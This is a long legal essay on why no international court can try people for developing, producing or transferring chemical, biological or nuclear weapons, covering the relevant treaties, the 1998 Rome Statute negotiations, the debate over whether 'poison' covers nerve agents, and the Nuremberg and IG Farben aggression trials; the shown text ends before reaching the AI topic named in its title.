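# Prosecuting the Development and Spread of Prohibited Weapons: The Gap in International Criminal Jurisdiction, and Whether Dangerous AI Development Could Be Covered

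## Which law binds states and which law punishes people

In arms control treaties, states promise one another not to make, keep or use certain weapons, or to hold no more than a fixed number of them. International criminal law allows courts to convict and imprison individuals for crimes such as genocide. Both deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but at different stages. The treaties cover a chemical weapon while it is still being developed in a laboratory, whereas international criminal courts have had jurisdiction over such weapons chiefly once somebody uses one.

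Lawyers call a weapon prohibited when a treaty bans its member states (States Parties) from possessing or using it. Today this mainly means chemical and biological weapons. Proliferation is a broader term that covers the unauthorised acquisition, making or transfer of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and of the means to make them.

### Two kinds of responsibility

Under the rules of state responsibility, a state that breaks a treaty must stop the breach and repair the harm. Other states can protest or impose sanctions. They can also sue in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between governments, if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. These cases do not lead to prison sentences. Under individual criminal responsibility, a person can be arrested, tried and sentenced for his or her own acts.

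A state and an individual can both be held responsible for the same act. The Rome Statute is the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court in The Hague (the Court, or ICC). Article 25 gives the Court power over "natural persons", meaning human beings and not governments or companies (International Criminal Court, 2021). The same article leaves the responsibility of states unchanged, so a general can go to prison for gassing a village while his country separately owes compensation for it.

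People often confuse the International Court of Justice with the International Criminal Court (ICC) because both sit in The Hague. A booklet the ICC issued in 2010 explains that the International Court of Justice hears cases between states, while the ICC tries individuals. *The role of national and international courts in compliance and enforcement*, a unit in the European Union's online course on non-proliferation, attributes this difference to the legal equality of states, which means that no state may judge another, though a state may prosecute individuals. A government that suspects its neighbour of making nerve gas therefore cannot put the neighbour on trial, but it may in some circumstances be able to try a person who took part.

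### The main treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) divides its parties into two classes. The treaty text, on the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and they promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. All other parties promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Because the treaty leaves five states in possession of nuclear weapons, the label "prohibited" fits these weapons less neatly than the other two kinds.

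The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) has no such privileged class. Its 189 parties, by the count in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and not to transfer them or help anyone else make them. The ban covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, as Tuzmukhamedov explains in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal introduction written for the United Nations. A small culture of anthrax in a vaccine laboratory is therefore lawful, while tonnes of it in a munitions plant are not. The Convention created no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult that party and, if that fails, complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members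 can veto a response.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) uses a similar purpose test and adds an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its list of banned acts is the longest of the three. Article I, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* page, bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring and using chemical weapons, making military preparations to use them, and helping anyone do any of this. But the article addresses these bans to "Each State Party", so every duty falls on a state.

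States can also withdraw from treaties, while a suspect has no comparable way out of criminal law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests", and the Biological Weapons Convention has a matching clause.

Unlike these three, the Rome Statute deals with crimes and trials. One hundred and twenty states adopted it at a conference in Rome on 17 July 1998, and it entered into force on 1 July 2002.

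### When the International Criminal Court may act

The Court can try four crimes under the Statute, often called the core crimes. Genocide is killing, or one of four other listed acts, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture and enslavement, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians in line with the policy of a state or organisation. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict, including the use of certain weapons. Aggression is planning, preparing, starting or carrying out a grave and manifestly unlawful use of armed force by one state against another. Only a person able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it.

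Judges cannot add to this list. Under Article 22, they must read each definition strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. They therefore cannot treat making nerve gas the same way as using it on the ground that it is nearly as bad, however strong that argument is morally.

Even for a crime on the list, the Court ordinarily has jurisdiction only if the conduct happened on the territory of a State Party to the Rome Statute or the accused is a national of one. A soldier from a country outside the Statute can therefore face trial in The Hague for a war crime committed on a State Party's territory, and a State Party's soldier can face trial for a war crime committed abroad. A country that has not joined may also accept the Court's jurisdiction over a particular crime by lodging a declaration. In any of these cases, a State Party can refer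 a situation to the Prosecutor, or the Prosecutor can open an investigation on his or her own initiative with the permission of the Court's judges.

The UN Security Council can remove the need for any link. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, it can refer a situation in any country to the International Criminal Court. It has done so for Darfur in Sudan and for Libya, according to the Court's *The crimes* page. A referral changes where the Court may investigate and whom it may try, but not the list of crimes, because Article 13 of the Rome Statute ties every route into the Court to the crimes in Article 5. Even if the Security Council referred a country with a large secret arsenal, the Prosecutor would still have to find one of the four crimes there.

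The Court's jurisdiction over aggression is narrower. Without a Security Council referral, it cannot try aggression committed by nationals of a non-party state or on the territory of one.

Even with a listed crime and a valid link, national courts come first, a principle called complementarity. Under Article 17, the Court must turn a case away if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute, unless that state was unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. Signs of unwillingness include a trial staged to shield the accused, unjustified delays, and proceedings that lack independence. A state is unable if its judicial system has collapsed or become unavailable, so that it cannot obtain the accused or the evidence. If no state has acted, complementarity does not bar the case. The Court must also reject a case that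 is not grave enough.

Complementarity limits the Court's existing powers and does not let it step in whenever national justice fails. If a government refuses to prosecute its own weapons makers, the Court does not gain power over them, because the question of whether national courts or the Court should go first arises only for conduct that is already one of the four crimes.

### From research to use

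A weapon passes through several stages, which the law treats differently. Research is finding out whether and how an agent or device would work. Development is turning that finding into a design, a prototype or a tested formula. Production is making the weapon in quantity. Transfer is giving the weapon, its ingredients or the know-how to somebody else, and it can happen at any point. Use is releasing the weapon against people.

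| Stage | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Not named; peaceful nuclear research protected | Not named; protective work stays lawful | No offence |
| Development | Not named; may count as "manufacture", depending on purpose | Banned | No offence |
| Production | Banned for all parties except the five nuclear-weapon states | Banned | No offence |
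| Transfer | The five may not give; the others may not receive | Banned | No offence of its own |
| Use | Not covered | Banned | War crime for listed weapons, in armed conflict |

Research mostly falls outside both kinds of law. This is understandable, because the experiments that show how a pathogen spreads also help people make vaccines against it. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the Biological Weapons Convention does not ban research into defences against the weapons it prohibits. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and paper studies leave no trace of either. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told an interviewer in 2005 that his agency had no mandate to look for every computer study on making a weapon.

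The two Conventions apply from the development stage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a vaguer threshold because it forbids "manufacture" without defining the word. According to Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, the negotiators argued at length over its meaning and settled on a set of tests based on the purpose of an activity. These are sometimes called the Foster Criteria, after William Foster, who then headed the US arms control agency. On that reading, a state can break the treaty well before it has a bomb if its activities are aimed at getting one.

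The rules on transfer vary more than the table shows. Besides the promises about finished weapons, Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars every party, nuclear or not, from supplying fissile material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the items are subject to international inspection.

Treaty law also started with use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. The Treaty of Versailles had earlier prohibited the manufacture and import of poison gas, but only for Germany. The first general ban on developing a whole class of these weapons was the Biological Weapons Convention, nearly half a century after the Protocol. A similar ban on chemical weapons followed two decades later.

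International criminal law has not extended back from the use of weapons to earlier stages in the same way. The relevant war crimes in the Rome Statute all begin with the word "employing", whether the weapon is poison, gas or, for states that accepted a later amendment, germs and toxins. Article 25 also covers attempts, so the Court can prosecute some conduct shortly before a weapon is released. But an attempt requires a substantial step that begins the execution of the crime, and a crew loading gas shells to fire at a village fits that description far better than a chemist in a laboratory. The crime of aggression reaches further back, to planning and preparation, but only of an armed attack by one state on another, which may or may not involve a prohibited weapon.

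### The gap

No international court has general jurisdiction over the development, production or transfer of prohibited weapons, meaning jurisdiction over those acts whether or not an attack follows.

The Security Council set up a tribunal in 1993 for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Like the Court's statute, the tribunal's statute named the use of a weapon as the crime. The book chapter *Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes* records that it listed the "employment of poisonous weapons". The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states about a weapons programme, but it cannot convict individuals.

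Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson, who ran the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, also found in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2003) that neither the Rome Statute nor the 1998 treaty against terrorist bombings covered anything beyond the actual use of weapons. They were campaigning for their own treaty to fill this gap, so they had a reason to stress it, but the Statute's later amendments support their finding. States have since added biological weapons, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect to the list of weapons crimes, and each addition begins with the word "employing".

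The gap is a lack of jurisdiction rather than a complete absence of law. National courts can try some of this conduct, and the two Conventions require their parties to prohibit it domestically. A person who made or sold a weapon might also be prosecuted for contributing to another crime, such as a massacre in which a buyer used it. Article 22 of the Statute expressly leaves open whether conduct outside its list is criminal under international law on some other basis. A lawyer could argue that developing biological weapons is already a crime under customary international law, but would have difficulty finding an international court with the power to hear the argument.

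### A minister, a scientist and a trader

Three invented people illustrate the problem. A defence minister, whose country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, orders a secret programme to fill artillery shells with nerve agent. She approves the budget and the site and conceals both from the OPCW. A chemist from the same country runs the programme. He chooses the agent, works out how to make it by the tonne, and knows what the shells are for. The third person is a foreign trader who owns an export firm in another country. He sells the programme corrosion-resistant reactors and precursors (the chemicals from which the plant makes the agent). His paperwork says they are for a pesticide factory, but he stopped believing that some time ago. At the outset, nobody has fired any of the shells.

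This mix of people is realistic. OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001), which sets out the Harvard Sussex argument, traces every such programme to the decisions of individuals, among them "government officials, commercial suppliers, weapons experts". Large programmes need all of them. A minister's order produces no weapons without a chemist, and a chemist in a country with a small chemical industry may be unable to make them without someone like the trader.

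The minister acts for her state, so her order puts the state in breach of the Convention as soon as development begins. The scientist's work also counts as the state's conduct because the scientist is on the government payroll. The trader acts only for himself, so his sales are not a transfer by his country, though his government may be in breach if it failed to prohibit and stop them. In all three cases, any breach of the Convention is the state's. Whether the three people can be punished depends largely on facts still open: whether either country has joined the Rome Statute, whether the shells are ever used and against whom, and how much the trader knew by then.

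## Trying a weapons programme as a war crime

A prosecutor pursuing the minister, the scientist or the trader would probably start with war crimes, because Article 8 of the Rome Statute, which defines them, is the only article that lists particular weapons. To convict under its weapons clauses, the prosecutor must prove that an armed conflict was under way, that the weapon is on the list, and that the accused employed it. A secret nerve-agent plant in peacetime can meet only the second condition. In wartime it may also meet the first, but not the third, because making a weapon is not employing it.

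### What the prosecutor has to prove

States have adopted a companion text, the Elements of Crimes, which lists the facts the prosecution must prove for each offence. In the copy held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the crime of using gas has four elements. First, the accused used a gas or an analogous substance or device. Second, the substance was of a kind that ordinarily causes death or serious damage to health through its asphyxiating or toxic properties. Third, the conduct took place in the context of an international armed conflict and was associated with it. Fourth, the accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

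An international armed conflict is one between states, and it includes military occupation. Article 8 has a separate list of crimes for wars inside a single country. That list does not cover riots and isolated violence, and its weapons clauses require protracted fighting between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Weapons programmes often run for years in peacetime, so much of their staff's work falls outside Article 8, whatever they are making. A war elsewhere in the country does not automatically bring that work under Article 8, because the work must also be associated with the fighting.

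Even if the plant is supplying an army at war, the prosecutor still has to show that somebody employed the weapon, and a chemist who fills shells and stores them in a bunker has not employed them. The negotiators in Rome treated threats and use as different things, which weakens the best counter-argument, that a government employs its gas by keeping it ready to frighten a neighbour. On 18 June 1998 several delegations asked for a clause on the "use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations press release *Use of Weapons of Mass Destruction Should Be Included* (1998), but the weapons clauses eventually adopted do not mention threats.

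The drafters of the Elements also considered the stages before a weapon is used. A footnote to the draft gas offence in the Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court's *Discussion paper proposed by the Coordinator* (1999) provides that nothing in the element is to limit existing or developing rules on the "development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons". The draft therefore left production and stockpiling to other bodies of law.

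Testing gas on an open range in wartime comes closer to the crime of employing it, because the prosecutor need only prove that the gas was of a deadly kind, not that it hurt anyone. But a test on an empty range attacks nobody, and the rule of strict construction would require the judges to resolve the doubt in favour of the accused.

Article 8 does cover testing weapons on people, under other clauses. It is a war crime to subject people in the power of an adverse party to medical or scientific experiments that kill them or seriously endanger their health, unless the experiment is justified as treatment and done in their interest. A chemist who gasses captured soldiers to find the lethal dose can go to prison, but one who develops the same weapon by testing it on sheep commits no crime under the Statute.

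### Attempt and preparation

The Court can also punish attempts, but this helps the prosecutor little. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the attempt must have failed because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions, and anyone who completely and voluntarily gives up the criminal purpose escapes punishment. An arsenal that no one has yet decided to use does not qualify, because there has been no failed attack. The mental element is a further obstacle, because Article 30 requires that the accused meant to engage in the conduct. A minister who built the weapons as a deterrent can answer, perhaps truthfully, that she hoped never to fire them.

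Ordering a war crime is also punishable, but only if the crime then occurs or someone attempts it. A minister who orders shells to be fired becomes liable once the gun crew starts to carry out the order, but a minister who only orders them to be built does not, because building them is not a listed crime.

Article 8 contains no offence of preparing to use a weapon, although the crime of aggression does cover preparation. States adopted the definition of aggression in 2010 at a review conference in Kampala, Uganda, where they also amended the weapons clauses. They had wording on preparation available and did not include it in the clauses on gas and poison.

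### The bargain of July 1998

The ban could have covered many more weapons. One option in the *Informal Working Paper on War Crimes* (1997), from the Preparatory Committee on the Establishment of an International Criminal Court, made it a crime to employ any weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, without listing specific weapons. Judges would have decided which weapons met that description, and nuclear weapons were obvious candidates.

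By the last week of the Rome conference, the Bureau, the small group of officials steering the talks, had narrowed its text to a short list of weapons generally considered prohibited, which still included chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. The debate on 13 July, recorded in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 33rd Meeting* (1998), consisted largely of complaints about that choice. India called the omission "a shameful compromise", made on the ground that it would win the Statute the widest acceptance. Ghana's delegate thought it made the list almost meaningless. Syria's delegate found it incomprehensible that the Statute should cover chemical and biological weapons but exclude "the most pernicious of all weapons".

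The nuclear-armed states refused to include nuclear weapons. Britain's delegate, Sir Franklin Berman, told the meeting that success required dropping them, along with aggression and the treaty crimes. The United States also wanted any future addition to the list to need the approval of every state whose nationals it would affect.

Four days later the chemical and biological clauses were gone. William Schabas, a scholar of international criminal law, quotes both in *Chemical Weapons* (2013). One covered biological agents and toxins, and the other covered chemical weapons as the 1993 Convention defines them. Schabas says negotiators removed them to appease non-nuclear states that thought it hypocritical to exclude only nuclear weapons, when chemical weapons were the "poor man's" weapon of mass destruction. This explanation fits the speeches of 13 July, but the deal was not made in open session.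 Singapore, explaining its abstention on the final day, complained that the two kinds of weapon had been "inexplicably dropped".

The general ban on cruel or indiscriminate weapons survived but has no effect. Article 8 makes it a crime to use such a weapon only if it is already under a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex to the Statute. Nobody has written the annex, so the Elements of Crimes has only a bracketed note that the elements of this offence will be drafted once the annex has something in it. Belgium tried to start an annex before the 2010 conference but found too little interest.

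On 17 July, India, describing itself as a nuclear-weapon state, made a last attempt to add "weapons of mass destruction, i.e. nuclear, chemical and biological weapons" to the list. Norway, supported by Malawi and Chile, moved that the committee take no action, and the motion passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions, according to the United Nations press release *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998). The conference then adopted the Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

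The 114 votes are poor evidence of what those governments thought about weapons, because delegations were protecting the draft as a whole. The chairman had presented it as a package in "a very delicate balance", and a second Norwegian motion blocked an American amendment on jurisdiction by almost the same margin, 113 to 17. Egypt accepted the whole text but regretted that it left out nuclear weapons, and *Conference on International Criminal Court Rejects Indian Amendment on WMD Dimension* (1998), in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, lists Benin, Mexico and the Arab Group among those who also voiced disappointment.

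These proposals would have done little to help prosecute weapons makers. The 1997 option began with the word "employing", and India's amendment concerned weapons whose use would be a crime. If that amendment had been adopted, the Court could have tried a general for dropping a nuclear bomb, but would have had no charge to bring against the people who built it.

### Whether "poison" includes nerve agents

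Two older clauses stayed in, one covering "poison or poisoned weapons" and the other "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Lawyers disagree about whether these words include modern chemical weapons such as sarin, a question that became more urgent with the gas attacks in Syria's civil war.

Dapo Akande, an international lawyer at Oxford, argued in 2013 that the Rome Statute's clause on poisonous gases covers chemical weapons, in a blog post that DIPublico reprinted as *Can the ICC Prosecute for Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria?* He starts from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which an interpreter begins with a treaty's words and uses its drafting history only as a supplementary aid. The clause's wording comes from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whose drafters meant it to cover chemical weapons. The 1993 Chemical Weapons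 Convention uses "toxic" where the Statute uses "poisonous", but the two adjectives mean much the same. Akande adds that if the clause does not cover chemical weapons, it is hard to see what it does cover.

Alex Whiting, a former prosecutor at the Court, agreed with Akande in Just Security's *The International Criminal Court, the Islamic State, and Chemical Weapons*. Ralf Trapp had earlier treated the point as beyond doubt on the same site, but Whiting was more open about the difficulties. Amal Clooney and Philippa Webb had argued the contrary in a law journal, and Belgium's attempt in 2010 to add an express ban suggests that some governments thought the Statute lacked one. Whiting thought the plain words should govern because nobody can establish what 120 states intended.

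Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, thinks this is wrong. He had agreed with most of Akande's analysis in *Syria, Chemical Weapons, and the Incoherence of the VCLT* (Opinio Juris, 2013), but objected to its treatment of drafting history. His full reply on the same blog, *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons*, argues that this history is unusually clear: states proposed to criminalise these weapons and the proposal failed, whatever each government's reason. He challenges his opponents to name one state that voted for the Statute believing it made the use of chemical weapons a crime. The Vienna Convention also requires interpreters to give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, and Heller thinks that rule applies here. He warns that powerful states outside the Court will be less likely to join if judges undo a negotiated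 compromise, and that a court that reads "poison" broadly may one day apply it to nuclear weapons, since radiation poisons people too. Heller would like all three kinds of weapon to be criminalised, but he argues that the treaty does not do this.

Akande has the stronger case on the text. Sarin causes death through its toxic properties, as the Elements of Crimes require, and the phrase "analogous liquids" covers the liquid form in which armies store it. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a chapter in a history of the Biological Weapons Convention, likewise says the Protocol's language helped define the use of chemical and biological weapons as a war crime in the Statute.

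The drafting record supports Heller more than Whiting allows. Besides Singapore's complaint, India protested on the final day that the Statute listed no weapons of mass destruction. Neither state voted for the text, but Cuba, which said it had joined the majority, also regretted the omission, though it may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Still, states could delete the express clause without agreeing to narrow the older wording beside it. The deleted clause was broader than that wording, because the 1993 Convention's definition covers precursors and chemicals that only incapacitate people temporarily, neither of which obviously meets the test of death or serious damage to health. So the deletion had an effect even if Akande is right about sarin. Heller's best remaining argument is Article 22, which requires genuine ambiguity to be resolved in favour of the accused.

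His fear about nuclear weapons is easier to answer. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that states had understood the old treaty provisions on poison and gas, including the 1925 Protocol, to cover weapons whose "prime, or even exclusive, effect is to poison or asphyxiate". The Case Matrix Network's online digest for war crimes lawyers quotes the passage in its notes on the poison clause. Judges can therefore apply the clause to sarin without applying it to a nuclear warhead.

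It remains unclear whether the Statute criminalises chemical weapons, as the Case Matrix Network warns. In *Twelve Years On*, a December 2023 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Devika Hovell described the debate as ongoing. However, Akande told the OPCW in January 2016 that users of chemical weapons could face trial at the Court, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Professor Dapo Akande addresses the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2016).

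The dispute is only about gas used on soldiers without excessive harm to anyone else. Heller accepts, and says everyone accepts, that the Court can try a person who deliberately attacks civilians with gas or causes disproportionate civilian harm with it. The dispute also concerns only the Court's jurisdiction, since Akande and Hovell both regard the use of chemical weapons as a war crime under customary international law. Neither reading changes the legal position of the people who made the gas.

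### What states added in 2010 and 2017

The original Statute's weapons clauses also applied only to wars between states, although most modern wars are internal. Tuiloma Neroni Slade of Samoa had asked in the debate of 13 July whether the conference really wanted to suggest that poison and biological weapons were acceptable in internal conflict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already found in the *Tadić* case in 1995 that the ban on using chemical weapons extended to internal wars. Under the 1998 text, even a court that accepted Akande's reading could not have tried a Syrian officer for the separate crime of using gas.

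At Kampala in 2010, states copied the clauses on poison, gases and expanding bullets into the list of war crimes for internal conflicts. The text in the ICC Assembly of States Parties document repeats the 1998 wording, and so leaves the same doubt about whether it covers chemical weapons. In December 2017, states added three kinds of weapon to the lists for both international and internal conflicts, despite objections that adding new crimes was unwise and even unlawful (Akande 2018, *Customary International Law and the Addition of New War Crimes*).

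| Weapon employed | Wars between states | Internal armed conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Poison or poisoned weapons | 1998 | 2010 |
| Asphyxiating or poisonous gases and similar liquids, materials or devices | 1998 | 2010 |
| Expanding bullets | 1998 | 2010 |
| Biological agents or toxins | 2017 | 2017 |
| Weapons that mainly injure by fragments invisible to X-rays | 2017 | 2017 |
| Lasers designed to blind permanently | 2017 | 2017 |
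| Weapons in the annex | 1998, but no annex exists | Not covered |

The biological clause covers weapons that use germs, other biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production". It closes much of the gap the negotiators left in 1998, and since toxins are poisons made by living things, it also settles the status of agents such as ricin. The word "production" describes the weapon, and a defendant must still have employed one. States took the description of the weapons from the Biological Weapons Convention but left out its ban on developing, producing and stockpiling them.

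These additions to the list of crimes do not apply to the nationals or territory of a State Party that has not accepted them, and the 2010 conference recorded its understanding that the same is true of states outside the Statute. Akande thinks a Security Council referral could avoid this limit, because a referral does not need the state's consent, but he concedes that the text contains no exception for referrals. Forty-five states had ratified the 2010 amendment by the time Hovell wrote.

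### Nuclear weapons and the general rules on attacks

Article 8 does not mention nuclear weapons, but a person who used one could still be tried under its rules on attacks by any means. It is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian casualties, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, that are clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. ICAN relied on these rules in its *Statement by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2022) to the Court's member states, and added that some nuclear attacks could be crimes against humanity.

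A nuclear strike on an airbase near a city would be harder to prosecute than one on a city centre, because the prosecutor would have to show that the harm was clearly excessive and that the accused knew it would be. Burroughs (1999), in *The Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice*, argues that nuclear weapons are inherently unlawful on this test because their radioactivity cannot be confined to a target. But Burroughs, who wants these weapons abolished, warns that the test has "significant elasticity", because a defendant may count the "overall" military advantage of an attack. A small warhead fired at a warship far out to sea might break none of these rules.

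The strongest authority on the lawfulness of nuclear weapons is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, requested by the UN General Assembly. The judges held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, since such weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the duty to spare civilians and avoid unnecessary suffering. But they could not decide whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven who voted against did so because they wanted an unconditional ban, so Burroughs counts ten judges for at least general illegality.

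The opinion would help an ICC prosecutor, within limits. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one concerned the conduct of states, not the guilt of individuals. A defence lawyer would quote the passage on a state's survival and point out that Article 8 covers violations "within the established framework of international law", which the judges had found uncertain on that question. The prosecutor could reply that under the same opinion states must never make civilians the object of attack, and that under Article 31 of the Statute taking part in a defensive operation does not in itself excuse a crime.

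The judges in 1996 also found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaty or custom. ICAN argues that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, has changed this. But the treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state had joined when ICAN made that argument. The judges declined to assess the policy of deterrence directly, so the opinion gives a prosecutor little to use against someone who builds or keeps an unused nuclear weapon.

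### The minister, the scientist and the trader

None of the three can be prosecuted under Article 8 for making or supplying the shells as long as the shells stay in their bunker. This is true whether or not their countries have joined the Rome Statute, and even if a war has since broken out.

Suppose war does come and the minister orders an artillery battery to fire the shells at enemy troops. She can now face a charge of ordering the use of poisonous gas, if the Court has jurisdiction over the attack, and her lawyers will argue, as Heller does, that the clause does not cover nerve agents. That argument will not save her if the target is a village, because the prosecutor can charge an attack on civilians and treat the gas as the means. If the victims are rebel fighters in her own country, the gas charge depends on the 2010 amendment applying there. She may be liable even without giving the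 order. Under Article 28, a civilian superior is responsible for crimes by subordinates under her effective control if she knew about the crimes or consciously ignored clear information about them, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or report them.

The scientist did not fire the weapons, and his years of work on the formula are not in themselves a war crime. If he tested the agent on captured enemy soldiers, the prosecutor can charge him with those experiments. The trader is even less directly connected to the attack, since his reactors and precursors reached the plant long before anyone loaded a gun. Unless a prosecutor can show that either man helped with the attack itself, in the sense that the law of complicity requires, only the minister and the soldiers who obeyed her can be charged with war crimes for the attack.

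## Trying the makers of arms for preparing a war of aggression

Aggression is the only core crime whose definition includes "planning" and "preparation", which makes it the obvious next charge against people who made a weapon that nobody has fired. Prosecutors brought similar charges after the Second World War, accusing a banker, an armaments minister and the managers of some of Germany's largest companies of preparing or waging Hitler's wars by supplying the means. Those charges failed, and the reasons still matter because the states that later defined aggression for the Court had a digest of the judgments in front of them.

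### Schacht, Speer and Funk

The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried the leading Nazis on behalf of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Its Charter gave it jurisdiction over "crimes against peace", the older name for aggression. These included planning and preparing an aggressive war as well as starting or waging one.

In 1946 the International Military Tribunal acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, the head of Germany's central bank and for a time its economics minister, who had found much of the money for rearmament. The tribunal called him a central figure in the programme and held his early work responsible for Germany's rapid rise as a military power. But it also held that "rearmament of itself is not criminal under the Charter," so the prosecution had to prove that he armed Germany as part of the Nazi plans for aggressive war. Schacht said he had wanted a strong,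 independent country whose foreign policy would command respect. The tribunal found that he had no part in planning any of the wars in the indictment and was not in Hitler's inner circle.

Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, after all of Germany's wars had begun, so he could hardly have planned them. He was also charged with waging them, but the judges held that his factories had helped the war effort just as "other productive enterprises" did, and that this was not waging aggressive war. They sentenced him to twenty years in prison on other charges, chiefly for his use of forced labour.

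The conviction of Walther Funk, Schacht's successor as economics minister, shows that economic work could still be criminal. The judges thought he was never a dominant figure, but they convicted him of crimes against peace partly because he took part in the economic preparation for particular attacks, notably those on Poland and the Soviet Union. They could not tie Schacht's work to a particular war.

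### IG Farben and the question of knowledge

In December 1945 the four occupying powers issued Control Council Law No. 10, a common legal basis for trying further suspects in Germany. Under it, American judges in Nuremberg tried doctors, generals, officials and businessmen. The largest of the companies involved was IG Farben, a chemical combine with 187,700 employees in 1942 and stakes in about 900 other firms.

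Prosecutors indicted 24 Farben officials in May 1947 and tried 23 of them; the other was too ill. They charged them all with planning, preparing and waging aggressive war, conspiring to do so, plundering occupied countries, and using slave labour. They also charged three with belonging to the SS. The evidence took 152 trial days and comprised 6,384 documents and the testimony of 189 witnesses.

United States Military Tribunal VI's *Decision and Judgment of the Tribunal, Statement by Judge Hebert, and Sentences* (1948) begins its discussion of aggression with the verdicts of 1946. The judges noted that the earlier court had convicted only men who were so close to Hitler that they must have known of the common plan, or who had attended at least one of four secret meetings between November 1937 and November 1939 at which Hitler disclosed his intentions. No Farben defendant had attended any of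 them. Following the Schacht ruling, the judges held that taking part in rearmament was a crime only if the person knew that it was part of a plan for aggressive war or that the arms were meant for such a war.

The prosecutors first argued that everybody in Germany knew Hitler was planning a war of aggression, since *Mein Kampf* had sold more than six million copies. The judges replied that Hitler had stressed his love of peace in public speeches up to 1939, and that foreign statesmen had signed agreements with him because they trusted his word. They asked whether "the common man of Germany believed less."

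The prosecutors then argued that Germany was arming so fast and on such a scale that anyone involved must have known it was preparing to attack. The judges thought this argument might work against military experts who knew the extent of the programme, but the defendants were chemists and salesmen. Whether an arsenal exceeds the needs of defence also depends on how well armed the neighbouring countries are, and the prosecutors had not proved that the defendants knew this or the extent of Germany's own programme. Farben's main products also had civilian uses, since nitrogen goes into fertiliser as well as explosives, and synthetic rubber into family cars as well as army lorries. The judges accepted that the men knew they were adding to Germany's war potential, but found that the evidence passed "from proof to mere conjecture" on whether they knew it was for attack.

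Carl Krauch, the lead defendant, was the hardest case. He sat on Farben's managing board and from 1938 was also plenipotentiary for chemical production under Hermann Göring, who ran the economic programme known as the Four Year Plan. In April 1939 he sent Göring a report with targets for fuel, rubber, gunpowder, explosives and chemical warfare agents, with the target for chemical agents to be met by mid-1942. He urged Germany to make its alliance a match for "practically the rest of the world". The judges read this as the advice of a man who thought his country was encircled and war was likely. Several of his targets ran to 1943, which gave little reason to think he knew of the attack on Poland planned for autumn 1939. They also found that he could not give production orders and that the army had never fully trusted him. They treated poison gas as one more item in the rearmament programme.

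The closest thing to a confession came from Georg von Schnitzler, Farben's chief salesman, who told his interrogators that by June or July 1939 the company knew Hitler would invade Poland if the Poles refused his demands. The judges gave this little weight because he had made many statements in prison, had corrected some of them, and seemed eager to please. Because he never testified, they would not use his statements against the other defendants at all. The conduct of Fritz ter Meer, Farben's leading technical man, also counted against von Schnitzler's claim. Farben was building a dyestuffs plant in England with a British company until the last days of August 1939, and ter Meer had planned a trip to America for that autumn.

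### Followers and leaders

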